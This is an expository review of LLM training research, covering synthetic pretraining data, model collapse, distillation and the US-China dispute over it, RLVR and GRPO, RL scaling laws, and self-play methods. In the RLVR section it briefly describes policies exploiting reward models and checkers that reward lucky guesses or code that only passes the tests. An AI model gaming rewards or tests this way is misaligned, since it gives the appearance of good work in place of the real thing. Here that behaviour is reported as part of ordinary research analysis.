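Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens, using different mixtures of web text and text generated by a 7-billion-parameter model. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on web text, and training only on "textbooks"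 that the model wrote from scratch gave a notably higher loss.

The speed-up is partly due to a weak baseline. Kang's web text was unfiltered, and a model that rewrites a messy page also cleans it up, so a developer who has already filtered the data should expect a smaller speed-up. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used a stronger baseline in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Training on DCLM, the strongest curated web dataset, gave an average score of 13.8.

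| Format of the rewritten text | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half high-quality web text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Questions and answers | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

The web text in these mixtures scored only 11.8 alone. A better choice of rewriting model later raised the score for tables to 17.2. Some of this gain probably comes from practice in the format of the tests. Tables raised a reading-comprehension score by almost 19 points but lowered the score on a test of choosing sensible endings for passages. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to separate the effect of better data from that of a closer match to the benchmarks. This problem affects Kang's result less, because learning a question-and-answer format does not lower loss on ordinary text.

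Larger rewriters did not help much in either study. Kang's 70-billion-parameter rewriter was no better than one with 8 billion, and in Niklaus's main experiment one with 27 billion scored below one with 1 billion. This is to be expected if the useful information comes mainly from the source text. Variety seems to matter more. When Niklaus and colleagues had Qwen3 rewrite 10,000 documents as maths problems, 7,619 of the results began with the same word. SmolLM2, a small open model, often left its solutions incomplete, but its outputs varied far more and made better training data.

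Rewriting training text helps most when text is scarce. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) tested small models trained on a tenth of the text optimal for their size. Rewriting that text was equivalent to up to 5.2 times as much unique data as repeating it.

### Model collapse

If models learn from text by earlier models, errors could build up over the generations. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words of a language, and each model learns only from a sample of 1,000 words by its predecessor. The chance that the sample lacks the word is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A model that learns from such a sample will not use the word, so its successors cannot learn it. Rare facts and unusual phrasings can disappear in the same way.

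In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. Later generations became worse at predicting real text, but the decline was minor when the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each round.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that the danger lies in throwing the real data away. In a simple regression model, if each generation's data replaces the last, the test error after n generations is n times the original error. If developers add the new data to everything they already have, the multiple is

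1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Their experiments with language models showed the same contrast. This is a good reply as long as developers keep enough real text, and can tell it apart from model output in whatever they collect from the web later.

Kang and colleagues found no degradation from rephrased text, which stays tied to real documents, but their textbook data showed some of the predicted damage. They tested only one generation of training. Filtering is another safeguard because a checker adds outside information each time, but it can't restore correct answers that the model has stopped giving.

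### Which stage gets the credit?

Synthetic data makes it harder to tell how much of a model's ability comes from pre-training and how much from post-training. The rewriters in Kang's and Niklaus's experiments were instruction-tuned models, so post-training one model improved the pre-training data of another. Rewriting skill learned in post-training probably mattered, since SmolLM2, the best rewriter in Niklaus's tests, had been fine-tuned on rewriting tasks. If a laboratory uses its latest finished model to prepare data for the next base model, the next pre-training loss will include a benefit from the last round of post-training. Yang (2026) avoided this in *Continually Self-Improving AI* by having a model generate its own extra pre-training data without help from any instruction-tuned model.

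*It's All Training* (2026) goes to the other extreme and merges all the stages into one, without separate SFT or reinforcement learning. Its dataset, SYNTH, contains almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A model with 600 million parameters trained on SYNTH beat two models of the same design by 11 to 17 points, even though those two had a short round of SFT after pre-training on Wikipedia or educational documents. The SYNTH model had no separate post-training stage, but the programs that wrote its data had learned to do so from the outputs of a leading language model. SYNTH's measured quality also depends on the test. It scored 10.0 on the benchmarks used by Niklaus and colleagues, well below DCLM's 13.8.

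How much compute distillation saves depends on whether the teacher's training is counted. When Liu and colleagues used a GRPO-trained copy of the student as the teacher, distillation matched the teacher's accuracy on maths with 2% of the compute that GRPO had needed. But the GRPO run has to come first and already produces the desired model, so distilling it raises total compute by 2%. Distillation does save compute when it merges several specialists. Liu and colleagues trained one model on maths and another on code, then distilled both into a single student. The whole process took 42% less compute than GRPO on both subjects together.

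Estimates of compute-equivalent gain can also leave out the cost of the teacher model. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations gave a gain of about 10 for 2.5% of the cost of pre-training, but that figure excludes the cost of the stronger model. Suppose a teacher costs 100 units to train and each student costs 2. The full cost per student is 102 units with one student and 3 with a hundred. A company that can query someone else's teacher pays 2 units per student plus the price of the queries.

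The United States and China are in dispute over that possibility. In September 2026, US authorities accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, compiles Anthropic's allegations that four of these companies had at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes the largest share, 28.8 million, to Alibaba. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that China's Ministry of Commerce called the US accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points out that American developers also build products on Chinese open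 models, although that is different from training a competitor on a closed model's answers against its owner's terms.

Accounts differ on how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, a US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

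The number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much they helped. Alibaba's alleged total is 36 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to distill R1, but 920 good examples were enough for a large gain in competition maths, so even DeepSeek's much smaller alleged total of 150,000 could have mattered. The timing is evidence against the strongest version of the American claim. The gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. Anthropic dates the Alibaba exchanges to April to June 2026, so they cannot explain the earlier narrowing.

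Earlier distillation might explain some of it. AsiaOne describes a November 2024 project in which researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into training examples for a Qwen model. SCSP also recognises real Chinese engineering gains and cautions that benchmark scores cannot separate them from the effects of distillation. To do that, a developer would have to train the same base model with and without the American outputs, and none of the accused companies has made such a comparison public. Without one, estimates of their compute efficiency will be too high by an unknown amount, because part of the work was done on American computers.

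## Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

DeepSeek mainly used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train R1, the teacher in its distillation experiments, to work through hard problems. In RLVR, a checking program replaces RLHF's reward model. The program compares the model's final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or runs the model's code on test cases for a programming problem.

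A program like this is harder to exploit than a reward model, so developers can train for much longer. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, answers got worse once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point for the reward model to misjudge them. But how far the policy has moved doesn't affect whether a sum is correct. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that when DeepSeek trained with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the policy's results on programming contests fell. The company therefore used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. By contrast, R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned from rule-based rewards alone, trained for 10,400 steps.

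DeepSeek also let R1-Zero move far from its base model. It gave the KL penalty a weight (β) of only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The penalty could therefore slow the policy's movement but did not keep it close to the original base model.

Automatic checkers can still reward bad work. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound solution, and code can pass every test but fail on other inputs.

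### Group relative policy optimisation

DeepSeek trained both models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which its researchers had introduced in 2024. PPO's value model is usually about as large as the policy, and it cannot easily predict the score partway through a long solution when the reward comes only at the end. GRPO uses the average score of a group of answers instead:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same problem.
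2. The program gives each answer a reward, here 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
3. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the rest of the group.
4. It updates the policy with PPO's clipped objective, applying an answer's advantage to every token in it.

The advantage of answer i is

A_i = ( r_i − mean of the group's rewards ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

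Suppose 2 of 8 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. A correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and a wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
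| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The software adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from the group, although generating it took as much compute as any other. When the model solves a problem 2% or 98% of the time, only 15% of groups of 8 contain both right and wrong answers, compared with more than 99% when it solves the problem half the time. Developers therefore need problems that suit the model's current level, and harder ones as it improves.

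GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it also reinforces the mistakes in a successful attempt and discourages the good steps in a failed one. It takes many attempts for the steps that tend to lead to success to receive more reinforcement than the others.

Partial credit can help when the model almost never succeeds. Clay and colleagues' smaller model never learned the film quotation from a right-or-wrong reward. They also tried a reward based on how few edits would turn the output into the quotation, and found that such rewards can teach a model things it had almost no chance of producing at first. For a maths problem, they had a language model give credit for any of five correct intermediate steps. This was practical because they studied a single problem and knew its solution. For most problems, deciding which steps deserve credit is much harder.

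### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek skipped SFT. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million answers over the whole run.

Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek scored the most common of 16 answers. On the hardest level of MATH, it rose from about 55% to 90%. The model's answers also grew much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, as the model increasingly went back over its work. DeepSeek had given it no examples of this, but the pre-training data may have included some, since DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in that data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

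AIME 2024 took place before the July 2024 cutoff of the pre-training data, so the data could have included solutions, although DeepSeek removed text that overlapped with the test questions. A Chinese mathematics competition held after the cutoff is a cleaner test. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base, scored 43.2%, a gap too large for leaked answers to explain.

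The R1-Zero run took 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, it cost about $202,000. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put the run at 3.75% of the compute for pre-training, which implies about 2.7 million GPU-hours and more than $5 million for the base model. The R1-Zero figures exclude DeepSeek's earlier trial runs on a smaller model.

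R1-Zero solved problems well but was a poor assistant. It mixed English and Chinese in the same answer and scored only 46.6% on IFEval. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it on thousands of readable examples, followed by more RLVR, SFT on 800,000 examples and a final round of reinforcement learning. These stages raised the IFEval score to 83.3% and the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 24.7% to 87.6%. On AIME, R1 scored only about 2 points higher than R1-Zero.

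### What OpenAI disclosed about o1 and o3

OpenAI had announced its first reasoning model, o1, four months before R1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1's performance improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. Two charts plot accuracy on AIME against compute on a logarithmic scale, but the compute axis has no numbers. When OpenAI launched o3 in 2025, it showed a chart in which o3's training used ten times as much compute as o1's. OpenAI has not published the total compute for either model.

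In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated the slopes from these charts:

| What increased | Factor | AIME accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1's thinking per question | 100 | about 20% to 80% |
| o1's reinforcement learning | 100 | about 33% to 66% |
| Reinforcement learning across o1 and o3 | 10,000 | about 26% to 88% |

The last row uses a different version of AIME. On these figures, 100 times as much thinking raises accuracy about as much as 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

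### A scaling law for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, looked for a law that would predict the result of a long run from its early stages. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that practised maths problems. They fitted accuracy on held-out problems with

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / ( 1 + (C_mid / C)^B )

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ the accuracy at the start, A the ceiling that accuracy approaches, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B the steepness of the rise. Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 60% and B is 2. At C_mid, accuracy is 40%. Doubling the compute takes it to 52%, doubling it again to 57.6%, and no amount of further compute takes it past 60%. Halving C_mid would bring the model to the same place for half the compute, but only a higher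 A would let it go further.

Khatri's team began with a method close to GRPO, without a KL penalty, and changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| More precise arithmetic in the final layer | Ceiling rose from 52% to 61% |
| A different loss function | Much higher ceiling |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| More problems per update | Slower start, higher ceiling |
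| A larger model | Much higher ceiling; it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute |
| Generating new answers without waiting for each update to finish | Faster, with about the same ceiling |
| Dividing advantages by a different standard deviation, or by none | Little difference |

The arithmetic matters because the machines that generate the answers and the machines that train the model on them use different software, which calculates slightly different probabilities for the same token. This mismatch distorts the ratio ρ in the clipped objective.

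The distinction between ceiling and speed is less firm than it appears in the table. After combining the best choices into one recipe, Khatri and colleagues reversed each choice in turn and kept the rest. Each reversal mostly affected speed and hardly moved the ceiling. A choice that raises the ceiling of a poor recipe may therefore have little effect on the ceiling of a good one.

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second. This can help a laboratory decide whether to continue a run, but the curve extrapolates by only a factor of two, and the held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

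Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the law on other subjects. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems, fitted curves to the first 200 steps and continued to step 350, nearly double the compute. The curves predicted later scores well for maths but less reliably for coding and planning. Over the first 200 steps, the S-shaped curve was often almost indistinguishable from a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Afterwards, the run on maths alone followed the straight line more closely, while a run that included coding problems levelled off. A fitted ceiling is therefore doubtful until the scores visibly begin to flatten.

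### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales poorly

Ord used the slopes from OpenAI's charts to estimate how much compute another large advance would take. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. Earlier estimates suggest that matching a 100-fold increase in pre-training takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute, which the model uses to think before answering. If reinforcement learning compute has to grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute for the same gain, it would have to increase by a factor of 1,000², or one million.

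Scaling up reinforcement learning at first added little to total training compute because it started from such a small base. In Ord's illustration, o1's reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training and o3's uses 10%, so the tenfold increase raises the total by less than a tenth. But a chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that its reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as its pre-training. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would raise the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5-fold. Ord concluded in October 2025 that one more tenfold increase would be the end of gains that required little extra compute, and that developers might have lost the ability to turn compute into intelligence effectively.

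He attributes the poor scaling to how little a model learns from each attempt. By his estimate, reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as next-token prediction. A rough calculation supports this. A right-or-wrong result carries at most 1 bit of information, and for a problem with a 2% success rate it carries about 0.14 bits on average. If an attempt is 10,000 tokens long, pre-training on the same number of tokens at Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 gives up to 28,000 bits.

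However, bits are a poor measure of what a model gains. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, most of Chinchilla's loss comes from unpredictability that no model can remove. Only about 3,500 of those 28,000 bits are left to learn, and many of them are unrelated to solving problems. A checker's single bit concerns exactly what the developer wants to improve. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose fivefold for less than 4% of the cost of pre-training. Liu and colleagues' experiments also count against the argument, because on-policy distillation gave their student models feedback on every token and still usually did worse than GRPO at equal compute.

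The million-fold estimate depends on several uncertain steps. The slopes come from one company's results on one competition. Ord finds that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to perform equally well on two other tests. That would fit a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether there was one. The final step also squares any error. If matching the pre-training increase took 300 times as much thinking instead of 1,000, the estimate would be 90,000 instead of a million.

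Reinforcement learning has no fixed slope either. In Khatri and colleagues' law, when B is about 2, close to the value they measured for their best recipe, a run needs only four times the compute to go from 20% to 80% of its total gain. Returns can therefore be much better than Ord's line implies before a run reaches its ceiling, and they are worse afterward. Developers can then raise the ceiling with a larger model, longer answers or a better method, all of which are more attractive than multiplying the compute of an unchanged method.

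METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably caused much of the speedup, but it has no decisive evidence. The losses that OpenAI published the same month show that progress in pre-training sped up too, whereas Ord had assumed it had stalled. His fear that more compute could no longer add much intelligence now looks wrong. His narrower point about the cost of another million-fold increase in reinforcement learning still stands, because none of these results isolates what reinforcement learning contributed.

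### Better training or longer thinking?

Ord also argues that most of the early gain from reasoning models came from letting them think for longer. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that he took to be its starting point. He plotted the newer model's accuracy against the number of tokens it used, then extended the trend back to the number the older model used. The gap between the trend and the older model's accuracy at that point is the gain from training. The rest of the improvement comes from using up to 30 times as many tokens.

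| Test | Total gain, in points | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, hardest level | 34 | 6 | 28 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the competition | 49 | 4 | 45 |

Epoch AI had attributed about half of the gain to training, counting all of the new model's improvement with its thinking mode switched off. But even in that mode, the new model's answers contained about twice as much reasoning as the old model's. Ord's method corrects for this, so it gives a better estimate of the gain at a fixed length.

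The trend is uncertain near its ends, because accuracy can't keep rising in a straight line as it approaches 100%. Anthropic may also have changed more than the reinforcement learning between the two models. Ord points out that any other improvement would mean reinforcement learning had an even smaller effect at equal length.

Longer reasoning is hard to separate from training. A model without this training does not usually gain 45 points from being allowed to write 30 times as much, because it doesn't use the extra tokens well. Reinforcement learning taught Claude to check its work and try another approach, and the extra tokens gave it room to do so. Neither would have achieved much alone, so the gains in the table can't be split between two independent causes. A fairer test would have the older model answer each question 30 times and score its most common answer.

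R1-Zero's average answer length and accuracy also jumped together after DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens after step 8,200. The higher accuracy ceiling that Khatri and colleagues found with 32,000-token answers fits this pattern.

The split matters most for costs. In Ord's example, reinforcement learning adds about 1% to the cost of training, but using the new ability in full makes each answer 30 times as expensive.

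### Tasks without a checker

RLVR is less obviously useful for tasks such as writing, planning research or giving advice, where no program can check whether the result is good. Training on mathematics could still help with these tasks if it teaches the model habits that are useful for them too.

DeepSeek tested an intermediate version of R1 before and after a stage of reinforcement learning focused on reasoning, so the results can be compared directly. ArenaHard, like AlpacaEval, uses a language model to judge answers to open-ended requests.

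| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 74.1 | 83.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.5 | 63.5 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| IFEval | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| ArenaHard | 77.0 | 73.2 |

The model improved greatly in mathematics and on knowledge questions that require reasoning. It hardly improved at following instructions, and its score rose on one test of open-ended answers and fell on the other.

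Cheng and colleagues found that transfer also depends on the starting model. They trained Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 on the same 48,000 maths problems with GRPO. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but had no general benefit. SFT on worked maths solutions did more damage than GRPO, and made Gemma worse on everything they tested outside mathematics.

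Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes which strategies a model chooses. On 240 questions, Qwen used an average of 3.24 different strategies in 16 attempts per question before training and 2.66 afterwards. Suppose a model uses algebra 50% of the time, lists all the cases 30% of the time and estimates 20% of the time. If only algebra and listing work on the training problems, and training runs to its limit in Cheng's theory, the model will use algebra 62.5% of the time, listing 37.5% and estimation never. If those preferences carry over fully to another subject, the model will do better on questions that need listing and fail every question that needs an estimate. SFT on solutions that all use algebra would also remove listing, which may be why SFT did more harm.

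These experiments used models of 12 to 14 billion parameters and short training runs on one or two subjects. Leading companies train on far more varied tasks, so their models may lose less of their other skills and transfer more of what they learn to new tasks. Most evidence on those models concerns how well they do open-ended work and doesn't separate the effect of each training stage.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked results and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI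 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models continued to improve exponentially on some of METR's measures. But METR's staff judged none of the new AI evaluations the models designed to be useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that being worse at something is different from improving slowly. He cites a test that compares models' scores for arguments in philosophy and AI safety with experts' scores. If the trend since 2023 continued, models would match the experts in the first half of 2028. He also cites a set of realistic legal tasks, of which GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

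These examples are good evidence that progress is not confined to mathematics and code. They are weaker evidence that RLVR transfers, because the same models also had better pre-training and probably some training on open-ended tasks. The gap could still be growing if models are improving quickly at open-ended tasks but even faster at checkable ones.

Todd also argues that checkability is a matter of degree, and that the usual methods still work on tasks that are harder to check, but take longer to do so. DeepSeek's experience with software engineering fits this. A program can test whether a bug fix works, but the tests ran so slowly that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3. On AIME, where checking an answer is nearly instant, R1 scored 79.8% and V3 39.2%.

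## Self-play

As a model improves, reinforcement learning needs harder problems and a way to check the answers. Self-play is one way to get both. Copies of the model supply the opponents, problems or judgements it learns from, so training can get harder as the model gets better.

STaR and rejection sampling on a fixed set of problems aren't self-play, because the problems don't change as the model improves. STaR takes both its questions and their correct answers from a fixed dataset. Some writers use the term more loosely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* classes STaR as self-play because the model writes its own training examples.

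### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The best-known successes of self-play are in board games. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level at Go without studying any human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with AlphaZero, which started with the rules of the game and a neural network with random parameters.

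For any position, the network outputs a probability p for each move and a prediction v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats three steps:

1. AlphaZero plays a game against itself. Before each move, it simulates many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried. This search produces new move probabilities, π.
2. When the game ends, the rules give the result, z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
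3. The training algorithm adjusts the network to predict the result and to imitate the search.

Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, the loss for a position is

(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

where the sum runs over the possible moves. Suppose the network gives move A 60% and move B 40%, but the search finds a flaw in A and gives it 20% and B 80%. The second part of the loss is 0.84, and it falls to 0.50 if the network learns to match the search. The improved network then guides the next search towards better moves, which gives it something better still to imitate.

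AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best network so far, and a new network replaced it only after beating it by a set margin. AlphaZero dropped this test and always generated games with its latest parameters.

AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, and the champion shogi program Elmo in less than two. It needed 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the training games. In 100-game matches after full training, it won 28 and drew 72 against Stockfish, and won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against Elmo. At Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, by 60 games to 40.

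Several conditions made this possible. Exact rules let AlphaZero play any number of valid games without outside help. They also gave every game a definite result, so it could not earn a reward by only appearing to win. Its opponent was always about as strong as it was. Winning was the only aim, so it didn't matter that the skill was narrow. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

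Writing an essay or giving advice has no such rules and no clear winner. Researchers who want to use self-play for language must therefore either pick a game and hope the skill transfers or find a substitute for a clear winner.

### Playing language games

*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses a game called Adversarial Taboo. One copy of the model, the attacker, is given a secret word and tries to get the other copy, the defender, to say it without identifying it as the secret word. The defender wins if it announces the correct word and loses if it guesses wrong. The game is a draw if neither wins within a set number of turns. A program can determine the result by searching the text for the word.

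Their method, SPAG, first trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to imitate games played by GPT-4, because Llama 2 couldn't reliably follow the rules. This raised its average on eight benchmarks from 49.2 to 50.2, and three rounds of self-play raised it to 52.6. But the self-play stage also included ordinary instruction data, and training the imitation model on that data without self-play gave 51.2, so self-play added about 1.4 points. When the researchers used two guessing games with no adversary, the model ended up below its original score.

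*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found larger gains with newer models. The models trained on noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which has only three cards. Each model played both sides with the same parameters and reasoned in words before each move. The table shows averages on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned each model on 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

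| Starting model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B, base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Surprisingly, such simple games help with competition mathematics. Better prompting can't explain all of the improvement, because the smaller Qwen3 model gained about 10 points even on the two tests where the base version's prompt included solved examples. GPT-4.1 classified the reasoning and found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the model's late games and 71% of its maths solutions.

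However, the distilled model, which had already learned to reason at length from R1's answers, gained only 1.4 points. Models therefore seem to learn mostly the same habits from the games as from ordinary reasoning training. Most of the game skill also came from ordinary post-training. Across six games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model had a win rate of 18.7%, compared with 57.6% for an instruction-tuned model without self-play and 59.5% for the self-play model.

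Here too, it mattered that the opponent improved along with the model. When the model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the model's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, and its reasoning scores levelled off once it had found strategies that beat that opponent. In self-play, its win rate against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50% and 53%.

Using one model for both sides also caused a problem, because some roles are easier than others. In noughts and crosses, for example, the first player might earn 0.4 on average and the second −0.4. SPIRAL subtracts the role's average from each reward, so a win, worth 1, counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and its benchmark scores fell.

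### Competing with and judging its own answers

A second family of methods doesn't use games. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which trains a model against its previous version. The previous version answers prompts from an SFT dataset, and the new version learns to distinguish those answers from the dataset's. The loss is the same as DPO's, with the dataset's answer as preferred, the model's answer as rejected and the previous version as the reference model.

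In the ideal case, each round changes the probability of an answer according to

p_new ∝ p_old × ( p_data / p_old )^(1/λ)

where p_data is how often the answer appears in the dataset and λ plays the part of DPO's β. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives the first 20% of the time while the dataset gives it 80% of the time. With λ = 2, successive rounds take the model to 50%, 67% and 74%. The steps shrink, and the model never passes 80%.

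The experiments followed this pattern. SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2. The first round added 2.7 points, the second 1.3, and the last two together about 1.0. Further SFT on the same kind of data achieved less, so SPIN got more out of the examples. But SPIN can't take a model beyond the quality of the dataset's answers. Chen and colleagues describe those answers as human, but the dialogues came from OpenAI's models, so the method is closer to distillation than its name suggests.

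In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the limit by letting the model judge its own answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer out of five. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them, and the researchers used DPO to train it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. They then repeated the process with the improved model.

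| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Answer length, relative to the first model | Agreement with human rankings as a judge | GSM8K (school maths) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After SFT | 9.9% | 1.0 | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| After one round of self-judging | 15.4% | 1.4 | 80.4% | 59.3% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 2.3 | 81.7% | 57.7% |

The model became a slightly better judge without any new examples of judging, which is the most promising result here. The win rate is harder to interpret because it comes from AlpacaEval without the correction for length, and the answers more than doubled in length. The researchers themselves also preferred the later models in a small blind test, but length can sway people too. The win rate did not improve on mathematics and logic questions, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They expect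 the gains to level off but ran too few rounds to see this.

### Setting its own problems

In a third family of methods, one copy of the model (the proposer) writes problems and another (the solver) tries to solve them. These methods differ in how they check whether an answer is correct.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) has the solver predict a short program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. A code interpreter runs each proposed program, rejects any that fail or behave unpredictably, and supplies the correct answer. SPICE has the proposer write questions from documents that the solver can't see, so the answers come from the documents. In Self-play SWE-RL, one copy of the model plants bugs in real software and another repairs them, with tests as the check. *Dr. Zero* (2026) relies on a search engine. R-Zero has no outside check and treats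 the solver's most common answer as correct.

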